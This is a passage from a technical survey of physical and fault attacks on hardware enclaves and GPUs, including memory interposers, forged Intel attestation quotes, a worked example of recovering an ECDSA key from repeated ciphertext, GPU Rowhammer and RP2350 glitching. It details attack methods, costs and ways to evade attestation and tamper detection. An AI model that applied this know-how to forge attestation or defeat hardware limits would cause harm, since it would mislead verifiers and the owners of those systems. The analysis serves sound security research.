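The version numbers needed protection too, or an attacker could have restored an old number together with the old data. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2019) describes how SGX arranged the numbers in a tree and kept the top inside the processor. To check a block, the processor follows the tree up from the block's number until it reaches a part it already trusts.

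Checking an integrity tree takes longer as memory grows. If each node of the tree covers eight below it, 128 MB of memory in 64-byte blocks needs seven levels, because 8⁷ equals the number of blocks. A terabyte needs twelve. Each extra level can require another read from memory, and the processor's cache holds a smaller share of a bigger tree's nodes.

Sources disagree on how much memory the old design could cover. Lee and colleagues give 128 MB, of which programs could use 93.5 MB, and say no processor offered more when they wrote. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, gives 256 MB. In *Poster*, a short account of the TEE.fail attack, Chuang, Seto and colleagues give 512 MB for the old design and 1 TB for servers. Even if the old limit was 512 MB, the server version had to cover about 2,000 times as much.

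Server TEEs therefore do without the version numbers and the tree:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

Deterministic memory encryption lets an observer recognise when a value returns to the same address. An attacker who can write to memory can also put an old ciphertext back at its original address, and the processor will decrypt it to valid but outdated data.

### How repeated ciphertext reveals a signing key

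ECDSA, a widely used signature method, needs a new secret number k for every signature. To save time, a program handles k a few bits at a time and looks up a precomputed value for each group in a table. A constant-time program reads every entry and keeps only the one it needs. But it still has to store that entry in memory, and the ciphertext there depends on which entry it chose.

Suppose that a toy program handles two bits at a time, so its table has four entries, numbered 0 to 3. It passes every entry through the same scratch location, first when it fills the table in order and later during each look-up. While the program fills the table, an observer on the memory connection records what appears at that location:

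| Entry | Ciphertext at the scratch location |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8F |
| 1 | C4 |
| 2 | 3A |
| 3 | 71 |

During the signature, the observer sees C4, then 3A, then C4 at the location. Without decrypting anything, the observer matches these to entries 1, 2 and 1, or 01 10 01 in binary, so k is 25.

The signature contains two public numbers, r and s, with

s = (h + r × d) / k (mod n)

where h is the hash of the message, d the private key and n a public constant. Anyone who knows k can solve this for the private key:

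d = (s × k − h) / r (mod n)

With n = 61, h = 10, r = 5 and s = 16, the private key is (16 × 25 − 10) / 5 = 78, which is 17 modulo 61. In practice, these numbers typically have 256 bits, but the calculation is the same, and one signature is enough. An observer who misses one look-up in this example has only four possibilities to try, and can test each against the public key.

### Reading addresses with a laboratory analyser

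In 2020, Lee and colleagues presented Membuster, the first practical attack on this connection. It targeted an SGX enclave on a PC processor that still had version numbers and authentication tags. SGX encrypted the data but not the addresses, because ordinary memory modules cannot decrypt an address. Membuster therefore read only the addresses, using an interposer that copied the address signals to an analyser. The analyser could record about 16 seconds of activity.

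The processor's cache was the main obstacle, because a read that finds its data in the cache never reaches the memory modules. The attackers changed 290 lines of the SGX driver, which requires administrator rights, so that the enclave's pages of interest shared a small part of the cache and kept pushing one another out. The driver also recorded which physical address belonged to which part of the program.

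One target was a spell checker, which looks up each word of a document at a memory address that depends on the word. Lee and colleagues recovered 44 percent of a document of 10,000 random words without the cache technique and 96 percent with it. *The Wizard of Oz* was harder to recover because its repeated words stayed in the cache. Running other programs to push those words out raised recovery from at most 21 percent to 85 percent. They also recovered 82 percent of the words looked up in a database holding an index of emails. During the attacks, the spell checker ran up to 36 percent slower, while the database ran 8 percent faster because its pages stayed in protected memory. Lee and colleagues ran each of these physical experiments only once because their access to the analyser was limited.

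Later work often cites Membuster for the claim that such attacks cost about $170,000. That was the purchase price of one analyser, and Lee and colleagues also listed others for rent at $6,500 and $8,000 a month. The $170,000 figure nevertheless supported the view that only a well-funded laboratory could attack server memory. Chuang and colleagues call the figure a vast overestimate.

### False addresses: BadRAM and Battering RAM

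*BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2024) required about $10 of equipment and one-time access to a memory module. At start-up, a module reports its size to the processor. If it reports twice its true size, the processor uses an extra address bit that the module ignores, so two addresses, called aliases, refer to the same memory location. SEV-SNP's ownership table protects a page at one address, but a hostile hypervisor can reach the same page through the other. The hypervisor cannot decrypt the page, but it can save the ciphertext and restore it later. *BadRAM* used such aliases to break SEV-SNP's attestation end to end.

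AMD responded with a check for aliases at start-up, which Intel's server TEEs also perform. Battering RAM (2025) evades this check with a $50 interposer for DDR4, the older of the two memory standards in current servers. The researchers say the device sits "quietly in the memory path" and passes the start-up checks (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). The attacker later switches it on, and it redirects protected addresses to other locations.

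The server version of Intel's SGX was more exposed than AMD's SEV-SNP in one respect, because it encrypts all enclaves' memory under a single key, whereas SEV-SNP gives each virtual machine its own. An attacker can therefore save ciphertext from a victim's enclave and restore it at the same address after the operating system has assigned that address to the attacker's enclave. The attacker's enclave then reads the victim's data as plaintext. De Meulemeester, Van Bulck and Oswald (2026) report that they could read and write any enclave memory and that they extracted the processor's provisioning key, on which attestation depends. On AMD servers with the latest firmware, they forged attestation reports and planted lasting backdoors in protected virtual machines.

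### WireTap and TEE.fail

WireTap (2025) used a passive DDR4 interposer, which records memory traffic without changing it. According to Keysight, such equipment costs up to $1,000. The attackers built a dictionary of ciphertexts, as in the toy example, and used it to extract an SGX attestation key from a machine with fully trusted status. They could then run a program outside any enclave and present valid evidence that it was inside one.

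Members of the same team then targeted DDR5, the memory standard of the newest servers. For TEE.fail, they built an interposer and assembled old logic analysers for less than $1,000, using second-hand equipment, tweezers and simple soldering irons. According to Goodin, one version of the setup fits in a 17-inch briefcase.

The cheap analyser could observe only one memory channel, but Intel requires at least eight memory modules, with 16 channels in total, to enable SGX or TDX. Chuang and colleagues therefore worked out which addresses belonged to which module and changed the operating system's kernel so that the data they wanted was stored on the observed module. They also forced the data out of the cache and paused the enclave at chosen points so that the analyser recorded at the right moment. An outsider using this method would also have to take over the server's software, which the server's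 owner already controls.

Chuang and colleagues targeted the Provisioning Certification Enclave, which Intel wrote and signed. It holds a key unique to the processor, the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), for which Intel has issued a certificate. The enclave uses the PCK to certify the Quoting Enclave's attestation key. SGX and TDX both depend on this enclave. They observed a signing operation, matched the encrypted table look-ups and recovered the PCK.

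They then made their own attestation key, signed it with the stolen PCK and used the new key to sign whatever quotes they liked. A verifier finds a valid chain from Intel's certificate through the PCK and the attestation key to the quote. The forged quotes can come from any computer, even one with an AMD processor.

The machine that supplied the key had the status UpToDate, meaning it had every security update Intel required. CyberLink had exposed its Blu-ray keys by accepting outdated machines, but a customer who accepted only UpToDate machines would still have trusted these quotes. Intel can replace a processor's keys through an update, but the owner can extract the new keys the same way. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the encryption engine.

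BuilderNet, a network that assembles blocks for the Ethereum blockchain, relied on TDX to stop its operators from exploiting users' transactions. On their own copy of the system, Chuang and colleagues showed that an operator with a forged quote could obtain the system's secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. They also attacked Secret Network's software again. This time they read a private key directly from its enclave and used it to get the network's master key, which better protection for Intel's own enclaves would not have prevented.

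AMD's newest servers have ciphertext hiding, a feature that prevents a hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory. It does not stop a device attached to the memory from doing so. TEE.fail recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in a protected virtual machine, even though the library's signing code was constant-time. These keys belonged to the customer's program. AMD's attestation keys are harder to reach this way because, unlike those of Intel's TEEs, they are not held in main memory.

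### A report borrowed from another computer

An Nvidia GPU with Confidential Computing, a feature that protects work on the GPU, produces its own attestation report. A customer who rents a protected virtual machine with such a GPU therefore checks both an Intel quote for the virtual machine and an Nvidia report for the GPU. Chuang and colleagues tested this setup with dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running applications in TDX.

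The attackers forged the Intel quote with the stolen PCK. For the GPU, they obtained a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer and presented it as their own. Nvidia's report did not identify the virtual machine using the GPU, so the customer could not tell that the quote and the report came from different computers. Having the customer supply a random number would not prevent this if the attacker can forward it to the other computer and return a fresh report.

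Both checks passed while the workload ran without any TEE protection. Chuang and colleagues showed this with a tool for running program notebooks and a chat interface for a language model. A user of the chat interface would have believed that the conversation was hidden from the operator, who could read it. The researchers write on their website, in a passage Goodin quotes, that an attacker doesn't even need to own a GPU.

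The borrowed report accurately described a real GPU, but that GPU was not doing the work. The attackers did not extract a key from it or defeat its protections. The scheme relied on software in the Intel virtual machine to connect the customer only to a GPU it had checked, and nothing guaranteed that software's integrity once attackers could forge the Intel quote. Nvidia told Goodin that physical controls, together with protections such as TDX, reduce the risk.

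### Dropped writes

DDR5 sends commands to memory differently from DDR4, which makes Battering RAM's redirection impractical. DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, interferes with DDR5 in another way. Its interposer corrupts a write command so that the memory module rejects it, and blocks the error signal that would alert the processor. The old data stays in memory and still decrypts correctly, so the processor uses it as if it were new.

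In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) applied this to the moments when a hypervisor moves protected memory, so the attack doesn't require a bug in the victim's software. On TDX, they put a protected virtual machine into debugging mode and forged attestation reports. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the effect on SEV-SNP is more limited and the attack costs less than $200.

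The following table compares the attacks. In each, the attacker used the hardware and also controlled the server's system software. The prices exclude the server and the researchers' time.

| Attack | Reported cost | Hardware | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membuster (2020) | $170,000 to buy an analyser | Passive DDR4 interposer, reads addresses | Text from two programs in SGX enclaves |
| BadRAM (2024) | About $10 | Altered memory module | SEV-SNP attestation broken |
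| Battering RAM (2025) | About $50 | Active DDR4 interposer | SGX provisioning key, forged SEV-SNP reports |
| WireTap (2025) | Up to $1,000 | Passive DDR4 interposer | SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Passive DDR5 interposer | Intel PCK, forged SGX and TDX quotes, OpenSSL keys on AMD |
| DDRop (2026) | Under $200 | Active DDR5 interposer | Forged TDX quotes, debugging access |

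### What remains after the device is gone

An inspector who opens a server during one of these attacks should find extra hardware at a memory slot. WireTap and TEE.fail also use cables connected to an analyser. Both attacks required slowing the memory down to suit second-hand equipment, and someone monitoring the server could notice the lower speed. DDRop's board, by contrast, is compact and runs at full speed.

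Once an attacker has copied the PCK, they can remove the interposer, put the memory module back in its slot and keep signing quotes. VoltPillager and the AMD glitch could leave solder marks on the motherboard, but here the soldering is on the interposer, which the attacker takes away. An inspector might find a record that the server was off for a while, but replacing a faulty memory module would leave a similar record. The processor is undamaged and still has its original key.

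### Out of scope, and partly repairable

Intel and AMD treat these attacks as out of scope. Intel did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, for WireTap or Battering RAM. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that full protection would add too much to the cost of running a server, and that the company was looking for a better balance.

The companies published these limits, but Goodin found that none of the chipmakers make them prominent and that some marketing contradicts them. Nvidia, for example, claimed that its TEE protects against anyone with physical access to the servers. Besides several organisations he named, Goodin counted more than a dozen others that gave confusing or false assurances about TEEs.

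The available technical measures cover only some of the attacks. Start-up checks catch a memory module that reports a false size but miss an interposer that becomes active only after start-up. Recent Xeon processors have an optional integrity mode that attaches a cryptographic tag to each block of memory, and Intel recommends it against attacks like Battering RAM. The tag exposes data that came from the wrong address, but not an old block returned to its original address with its old tag, and no tag can detect a device that only reads the traffic.

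Programmers can hide repetition themselves. TEE.fail suggests filling half of every 128-bit block with a counter that starts from a random value, so that no block repeats. This doubles the space sensitive data takes up. Customers could do this in their own programs but not in Intel's Provisioning Certification Enclave, because only Intel can change its code.

A thorough repair needs different hardware. *SecDDR* (2022) proposes memory modules that contain a secret key and use a shared counter to authenticate their traffic with the processor. The memory manufacturer would have to certify each module, and owners would have to replace their existing ones. De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues mention placing the memory much closer to the processor, which removes the memory slot but fixes the amount of memory when the chip is made. They list stronger encryption as the other principled remedy,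 and note that Intel, AMD and Arm have abandoned it.

### Proof that a machine is in a trusted place

Attaching an interposer requires physical access, so customers have looked for proof that a server is in a guarded building, which ordinary attestation does not provide. Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers behind WireTap and TEE.fail, told Goodin that a user cannot tell whether a server is in a reputable data centre or an attacker's basement.

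Some networks restricted their membership. After WireTap, Secret Network accepted only known operators on a list and stopped admitting new ones. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes a more general method, in which the organisation that runs a server reads the unique identifier of the server's processor and issues a certificate for it. A customer carries out ordinary attestation, then checks that the identifier in the attestation evidence matches the one in the certificate.

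An attacker who has extracted the PCK from a processor at home cannot pass this test, because Intel's certificate ties the PCK to that processor's identifier and the organisation has issued no certificate for that processor. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's measurements. If a machine is sold or compromised, the organisation can revoke the machine's certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD.

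Sakurai describes *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025) as linking a protected virtual machine to a TPM on the cloud company's server, with the company certifying the TPM's key. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, instead keeps a shared register of processors and their locations. Its members may visit a machine in person or attach radio tags that show tampering, and a majority must approve each entry.

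Proof of ownership also helps with a weakness that involves no physical attack. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted internet connection. The research found that an attacker could silently divert a customer's connection from a legitimate server to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented this diversion. Sakurai argues that a certificate from the organisation would at least confine the connection to machines that outsiders cannot physically attack.

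These measures protect a customer who trusts the cloud company to guard its buildings, but some gaps remain. Elod, a user on Intel's forum, points out in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform* that someone could extract a processor's key months or years before its installation, for instance from a second-hand chip, and use it later. Quotes forged with that key would carry an identifier that the new owner has certified in good faith. Sakurai suggests resetting a machine's attestation data when the machine arrives. Goodin notes that a government could also order a cloud company to attack its own servers.

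Certificates issued by a machine's owner are of almost no use to a verifier who distrusts that owner. For example, a regulator might want to confirm that a company runs only permitted workloads in its own data centre. The company could issue a truthful certificate for each of its processors, then attach an interposer to one of them, extract the PCK and sign false quotes that carry the correct identifier. The quotes would match the certificates because the company is both the attacker and the organisation that vouches for the machine. Sakurai's threat model excludes this case by assuming that the attacker cannot reach the organisation's machines.

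An independent register is somewhat better, because the owner does not write the entries alone. A visitor can confirm that a processor was in a particular rack on a given day, but the owner can open the server after the visitor leaves. To rely on the location, the regulator would need someone other than the owner to control access to the machine, or a reliable way to tell afterwards whether the owner had opened it.

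## What has been shown on Nvidia's AI accelerators

Nvidia's AI accelerators have no memory slot into which an attacker could insert an interposer. The Hopper-generation H100 and H200 and the newer Blackwell-generation B100 and B200 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips inside the same package as the processor. An attacker would have to open the package to reach the connection between the memory and the processor.

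Hopper was also the first generation with Confidential Computing, Nvidia's version of a TEE. Nvidia has published little about how it works. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs much of the design from patents, talks, open-source drivers and experiments on an H100.

### From the fused key to an attestation report

An H100 contains several small security processors besides the units that do the calculations. The best public description of their start-up order is a forum post by an Nvidia engineer. The Foundation Security Processor starts first. Its boot ROM checks its firmware, as does a separate Microchip security chip on some boards. The Foundation Security Processor then checks the first firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU's resources, and that firmware checks the rest. A third processor, SEC2, starts last.

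Nvidia ships the GPU System Processor's firmware with the driver, so the server's software handles the firmware files at every start. The owner can replace a file, but the GPU should reject any file without Nvidia's signature.

Each GPU has a Device Identity Key for attestation, burned into its fuses at manufacture. According to Gu and colleagues, only SEC2 can read it. The GPU also derives an attestation key, which signs the reports, from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware. This makes the attestation key depend on the firmware's contents, which is similar to the fix that researchers proposed for AMD, whose key depends on the firmware's version number.

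A verifier follows a chain of five certificates to Nvidia's root and checks with an Nvidia server whether any have been revoked. It then compares up to 64 measurements in the report with reference values that Nvidia publishes. The Device Identity Key signs the certificate for the attestation key, so anyone who copied the identity key could forge reports, as the TEE.fail attackers did with Intel's PCK.

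### Links between the chips

In confidential mode, an H100 works with a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. The GPU and the virtual machine's driver agree on a master secret and derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic. The sender encrypts data and places it in ordinary memory that both sides can reach, and the receiver decrypts it. A counter changes with every message, so an old message that an attacker resends fails its check. The memory encryption on Intel and AMD servers lacks this protection against replay.

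A firewall also blocks the server's operator from accessing the GPU's memory and most of its control registers. To test it, Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million positions in the register space. With confidential mode on, 99.78 percent returned zero and 1,042 returned some other value. Nvidia has not documented what most of these registers do, so outsiders cannot tell whether leaving them readable is safe.

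### Whether the GPU encrypts its memory

Nvidia's Hopper-generation H100 appears to leave its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) unencrypted, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025). The H100 also leaves NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs, unprotected, so confidential traffic between H100s has to go through the host computer.

The evidence on Blackwell is less clear. Chrapek and colleagues write that the B100 encrypts both HBM and NVLink, but they could not test one because no cloud company yet offered it in confidential mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports tests of the B200. Its introduction describes data in GPU memory as encrypted, but its detailed list of what the system encrypts includes only transfers to and from the host, the command channel and NVLink. The tests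 measured speed and did not check any security property.

Performance measurements do not show whether Blackwell's HBM is encrypted. Chrapek and colleagues expected memory encryption to slow Blackwell noticeably, because it caused much of the slowdown on ordinary processors. But Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode slowed a well-configured single B200 by less than 1 percent. This could mean that the HBM is unencrypted, that encryption barely slows the chip, or that the chip encrypts its memory whether or not confidential mode is on.

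The package is the main physical protection for an H100's memory. An attacker who connected a probe inside the package could read data directly, without building a dictionary of ciphertexts. Nvidia's threat model excludes this attack. Gu and colleagues consider the attack technically difficult because of the dense layers of wiring, and think the attacker would probably destroy the chip.

Confidential mode is also optional. The setting can be stored in a small memory chip attached to the GPU and takes effect at the next reset. Owners have some reason to leave it off, since Asad and Grunseid found that it slowed training on eight B200s by 10 to 13 percent. The mode protects a customer from the server's owner. A limit on what the owner can do would have to be in firmware that the GPU checks whether confidential mode is on or off.

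### What outsiders found and could not examine

Gu and colleagues added monitoring code to Nvidia's open-source drivers and searched the shared memory for unprotected data. The GPU and driver encrypted the contents of commands but left much of the related bookkeeping data readable, so the operator could see when commands ran and sometimes infer their type. The operator might also be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands by changing the pointers that mark the next command in the queue.

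An observer could also estimate the size of transfers between the driver and the GPU System Processor from their timing. Across 4,394 transfers, those of 4,096 bytes took visibly longer than small ones. SEC2 can decrypt data but cannot encrypt it, so the signals it sends when it finishes a task are unprotected. An attacker could tamper with the signal that indicates to the driver that SEC2 has erased a region of memory. Gu and colleagues reported all of this to Nvidia. None of it exposed a customer's data or a device key.

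The researchers could not inspect the firmware inside the GPU, and Nvidia's sources are inconsistent about whether the Foundation Security Processor or SEC2 performs attestation. The part of the CUDA software that sends customers' programs and data to the GPU is also closed-source, so they marked the security of that path as unknown. Their machine did not support confidential mode across several GPUs. The study is therefore good evidence about the link between the processor and the GPU, but it provides little evidence about how well the GPU's own boot ROM or fuses would withstand an attack.

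Gu and colleagues also point out that compromising the protected virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection. The TEE.fail attackers exploited this dependence.

### Bit flips in GPU memory

The first published fault attack on the memory of a separate graphics card used only software, through a technique called Rowhammer. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in a row of such charges, and opening one row slightly disturbs its neighbours. The chip periodically refreshes every row to restore its charge, but a program that opens the same row often enough before the next refresh can flip bits in the rows beside it.

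In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) tried to flip bits in the memory of three Nvidia cards by repeatedly opening rows. They succeeded on the A6000, a workstation card whose GDDR6 memory sits in separate chips around the processor. A program could open rows in one section of the memory about 500,000 times within one refresh period of about 22 milliseconds. Flipping a bit took at least 12,300 openings of a single row.

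The memory had a defence that tracked up to 16 busy rows and refreshed their neighbours early. The attackers overwhelmed it by opening more than 16 rows in turn, but these had to share the same total:

openings per row ≤ 500,000 / number of rows

With 24 rows the limit is about 20,800, and the researchers achieved about 16,000. With more than 40 rows the limit falls below 12,300 and the attack should fail. This narrow margin helps explain why they found only eight bit flips in the four sections they tested.

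Flipping a single bit in one image-recognition model cut its accuracy from 80 percent to below 0.1 percent. Like many models, it stored its weights as 16-bit numbers, in which five bits hold an exponent. The flip changed the highest exponent bit of one weight from 0 to 1. This multiplies an ordinary weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.02 becomes about 1,300. The attacker had to share the GPU with the victim, and error correction had to be off.

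Several stronger attacks followed in 2026. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) changed the GPU's page tables, which determine what memory each program can reach. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *GPU Rowhammer Attacks Beyond Data Corruption*, an ordinary GPU program could then read and write any GPU memory, and use bugs in Nvidia's driver to take over the whole computer. The attack worked even when the IOMMU, which limits the parts of main memory a device can access, was on. The team told Nvidia in November 2025, and CyberInsider's *New GPUBreach attack achieves root access via memory corruption* reports that Nvidia said it might update its existing Rowhammer advice.

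That advice was to turn on error correction. These cards store one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data, enough to repair one flipped bit or detect two. With three flips, the hardware may "correct" the data to another wrong value without detecting the error. Earlier attacks produced too few flips for two or three to fall in the same 16 bytes.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) removed that safeguard. Earlier attacks opened all the rows in the pattern equally often. GPUThor opened the rows beside the target up to 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer had, and used the other rows only as decoys for the defence. The table below gives the numbers Lin and colleagues compiled, all with error correction off.

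| Attack | Cards with bit flips | Flips per gigabyte | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 | Ruined accuracy of AI models |
| GeForge | A6000 | 18 | Control of the computer, IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 | Control of the computer, IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 758 | Control of the computer, IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | About 73,000 to 378,000 | Control of the computer with error correction on |

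GPUThor tested the last effect on an A6000. Finding suitable bits took about four days, after which the attack gained control of the GPU's memory in under two minutes. The attack even used some double flips that the card detected, which was possible because the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds before it stopped the program.

None of these attacks has been shown to flip a bit in HBM. GPUHammer failed on the A100 and GPUThor failed on the A30, which both use HBM. GPUThor also failed on several newer cards with other memory. But error correction inside the A100's memory may have hidden single flips, and later attack patterns may do better, as GPUThor's did on the A6000. Neither paper reports tests on an H100 or a Blackwell accelerator.

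The attacks also assume an ordinary user who wants control of someone else's computer. An owner already has that control, and one trying to get around a limit would be more interested in the GPU's firmware, part of which runs from the GPU's own memory after the signature check. A well-placed bit flip in that memory could in principle change the firmware without a forged signature. This is an inference from the start-up sequence that Gu and colleagues describe, and neither GPUHammer nor GPUThor attempted such an attack.

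Rowhammer can leave a record when error correction is on. The GPU counts the errors it corrects. After an error it cannot correct, it permanently retires the affected row and substitutes a spare at the next reset. On the A6000, GPUThor used up the eight spares in one section of memory within 18 hours, and the card then marked itself as defective. An inspector could read these records, but failing memory would produce similar ones. Triple bit flips that the hardware does not detect do not cause it to retire a row, and the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

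### The Lite Hash Rate limiter

Nvidia has already sold GPUs that restricted one kind of work without sending reports to anyone. In early 2021, gamers struggled to buy graphics cards because people were using them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In February, Nvidia announced that its new GeForce RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. It later added the limiter to other gaming cards and called them "Lite Hash Rate", hash rate being the usual measure of mining speed.

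Nvidia said that removing the limiter would take more than a modified driver. The driver, the chip and the card's firmware performed a secure handshake that was supposed to prevent a bypass.

In March 2021, Nvidia released a test driver for developers that removed the mining limit on the RTX 3060. Nvidia said the driver contained code meant for internal use and withdrew it, but miners already had copies. The handshake could not prevent this because the driver was a genuine Nvidia release.

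The limiter on the other cards lasted longer. In August 2021 NBMiner, a mining program, recovered about 70 percent of full speed. In May 2022 NiceHash, a company that runs a market for mining power, released software that restored full speed on most of the restricted cards, and NBMiner soon did the same.

These circumventions used only software and did not require miners to open a card, glitch a chip or extract a key. The limiter had to detect mining from how a program behaved, so developers could change the program, watch the speed and try again. A rule based on something easier to measure, such as the number of connected GPUs, would give them less room for this kind of trial and error.

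The limiter withstood about 15 months of attempts by people who could earn money by defeating it. After that, any owner could download software to bypass it, and a card that had mined at full speed looked like any other. Nvidia could learn that the limiter had been defeated because the developers advertised their software to attract users, but someone who wanted the extra speed only for themselves would have had no reason to announce it.

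### Has anyone extracted a device key?

Gu and colleagues list published attacks on Nvidia GPUs that use electromagnetic signals, shared caches, injected code and weak isolation between users. Neither their list nor the review of GPU vulnerabilities in GPUThor, published in September 2026, includes a physical extraction of the Device Identity Key from an H100, H200 or Blackwell chip. Such an extraction may have been reported elsewhere, because neither paper was meant to catalogue attacks on device keys.

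Even a complete lack of published extractions would be weak evidence that the chips can resist extraction. Few researchers can afford to try, because an H100 costs about $30,000 by Chrapek and colleagues' estimate, and fault attacks can ruin the equipment. Many researchers therefore rent GPUs from cloud companies, as Chrapek and colleagues did, which leaves them without the physical access they would need to solder wires to the GPU. The chips are also fairly new. The H100 went on sale in 2022, whereas the Xbox One's boot ROM went more than 12 years without a public break.

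The Tegra X1, an earlier Nvidia chip, had a boot ROM flaw called Fusée Gelée, and plutooo later extracted the root keys of its security processor by lowering the voltage. These attacks do not carry over to Hopper, which has a different design, but Nvidia's record gives no particular reason for confidence.

Anyone with a strong reason to extract a GPU's key also has reason to keep quiet about it, because Nvidia can make the key useless by revoking the GPU's certificate once it learns that the key has been copied. Attackers may not have needed a copied key so far, since the TEE.fail attackers could borrow a valid Nvidia report from another computer.

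## Hardware built to notice an attack

The RP2350 is a microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip, from the British computer maker Raspberry Pi. Its security features are meant to resist attacks even by its owner. *Of Boot Vectors and Double Glitches*, the announcement of a conference talk about attacks on the chip, describes it as one of the first generally available microcontrollers with active defences against fault injection. Raspberry Pi paid people to break its security, and at about a dollar each, researchers can risk damaging the chips in a way they can't with Nvidia's accelerators.

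### The RP2350 challenge

The RP2350, which went on sale in August 2024, keeps its keys and security settings in antifuses, which permanently create an electrical connection when programmed, rather than breaking one as ordinary fuses do. Software can lock parts of this memory against later reading. A redundancy coprocessor supports the boot ROM by validating important values and checking that steps run in the right order. It also adds delays of random length, a defence that the Xbox One used too.

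Security specialists tested the chip before its launch, but Raspberry Pi's *Can you hack our new chip* conceded that "everything is hackable given enough time and resources". The company offered $10,000 to the first person to read a 128-bit secret from a locked chip within a month. Nobody managed it, so Raspberry Pi doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of 2024. In January 2025, Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* announced four successful attacks by contestants and a fifth by Hextree, a company hired to test the chip. All five attacks required physical access. Raspberry Pi paid each of the four winning contestants the full $20,000.

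### How well the glitch detectors worked

The RP2350 has four glitch detectors. IOActive's *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures Part 1* (2025) explains that each contains two storage cells that should always agree. If a glitch flips one cell, the disagreement triggers the detector. A glitch that flips both would leave them in agreement, so the designers added a delay to one cell, which makes the two disagree at the next clock tick. When triggered, the detector resets the chip, and a status bit records that a detector caused the latest reset.

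IOActive, a security company and one of the four winners, measured how often a voltage glitch could disrupt a simple test program without triggering a detector. At the two lowest sensitivity settings, the detectors detected nothing, and almost 14 percent of glitches succeeded. At the next setting, nearly 7 percent succeeded. At the highest setting, the success rate fell to about 0.00016 percent, or one in 625,000. The equipment made about 30 attempts a second, so a success took just under six hours on average.

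The highest setting therefore made success almost 90,000 times rarer, while requiring a second glitch on the Xbox One made it only 100 times rarer. IOActive also made its attack easier by using a test program that repeated the vulnerable instruction every few clock cycles and restarted quickly. The company estimates that the same method could take several months against a real product, and thinks the RP2350 may be one of the most secure general-purpose microcontrollers on sale.

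A reset is a mild response, however, because the attacker can try again. If a chip instead disabled itself after 100 detected glitches, and it detected every failed attempt, an attacker with a success rate of one in 625,000 attempts would break only about one chip in 6,250. But if electrical noise set off the detectors, those harmless events would also count toward the 100, and the chip could disable itself without being attacked. The chip would also need to store its count where the attacker could not reset it.

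### Faults the detectors could not sense

Most of the winners did not rely on one chance in 625,000. They found faults that the detectors were badly placed to sense.

Aedan Cullen disturbed the antifuse memory's own power supply, which the detectors do not monitor. At start-up, a circuit reads the security settings from this memory. To catch power failures, it also reads a fixed, known word close to each important read and checks it. But when the memory lost power, it kept returning the last value read from it. Cullen cut the power just after a read of the known word, so the check passed but the circuit received that word again in place of the settings. Interpreted as settings, the word happened to turn on debugging and a pair of processor cores that the owner had disabled. Cullen could then read the secret. mkesenheimer describes reproducing the attack in *Glitching the Raspberry Pico with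 a Raspberry Pico*.

Marius Muench glitched the chip's main power supply while it handled a restart command sent over USB. One restart mode jumps to a chosen address without checking a signature, and only signed software should be able to request it. Raspberry Pi had hardened the receiving code against faults, but that code passes the request to a shared routine written on the assumption that the request is already safe. Muench made the processor skip a single instruction there, which selected the dangerous mode and let him run his own program. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the detectors were calibrated for the chip's normal 150 MHz clock, whereas the USB code runs on a slower one.

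The detectors also sense disturbances only at particular places on the chip, so a laser or an electromagnetic pulse can cause a fault in a small area without triggering them. Kévin Courdesses ground away part of the package and fired a laser at the back of the silicon just before the boot ROM computed the hash for its signature check. The fault made the boot ROM hash genuine signed firmware, which he had also supplied, instead of his unsigned program. The check passed, and the chip ran the unsigned program.

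Hextree left a page of the antifuse memory unlocked by using well-timed electromagnetic pulses to disturb two instructions in the routine that locks it. The routine calculates each lock setting twice, compares the results and reads the setting back after writing it, but Hextree could still cause both faults with reasonable reliability. The company also found that an attacker could measure the coprocessor's random delays from outside the chip, which weakens them as a defence against precisely timed faults.

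IOActive's winning attack didn't involve a fault. Its team opened the chip and scanned the antifuse memory with a focused ion beam, under which connected and unconnected cells look different. The detectors are no help here, because they work only while the chip is running. So far the method reads cells in pairs and shows only whether at least one of the two holds a 1. If a random 128-bit key fills 64 such pairs, about 16 pairs will show 0, which reveals both bits. Each of the other 48 leaves three possibilities:

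remaining keys ≈ 3⁴⁸ ≈ 2⁷⁶

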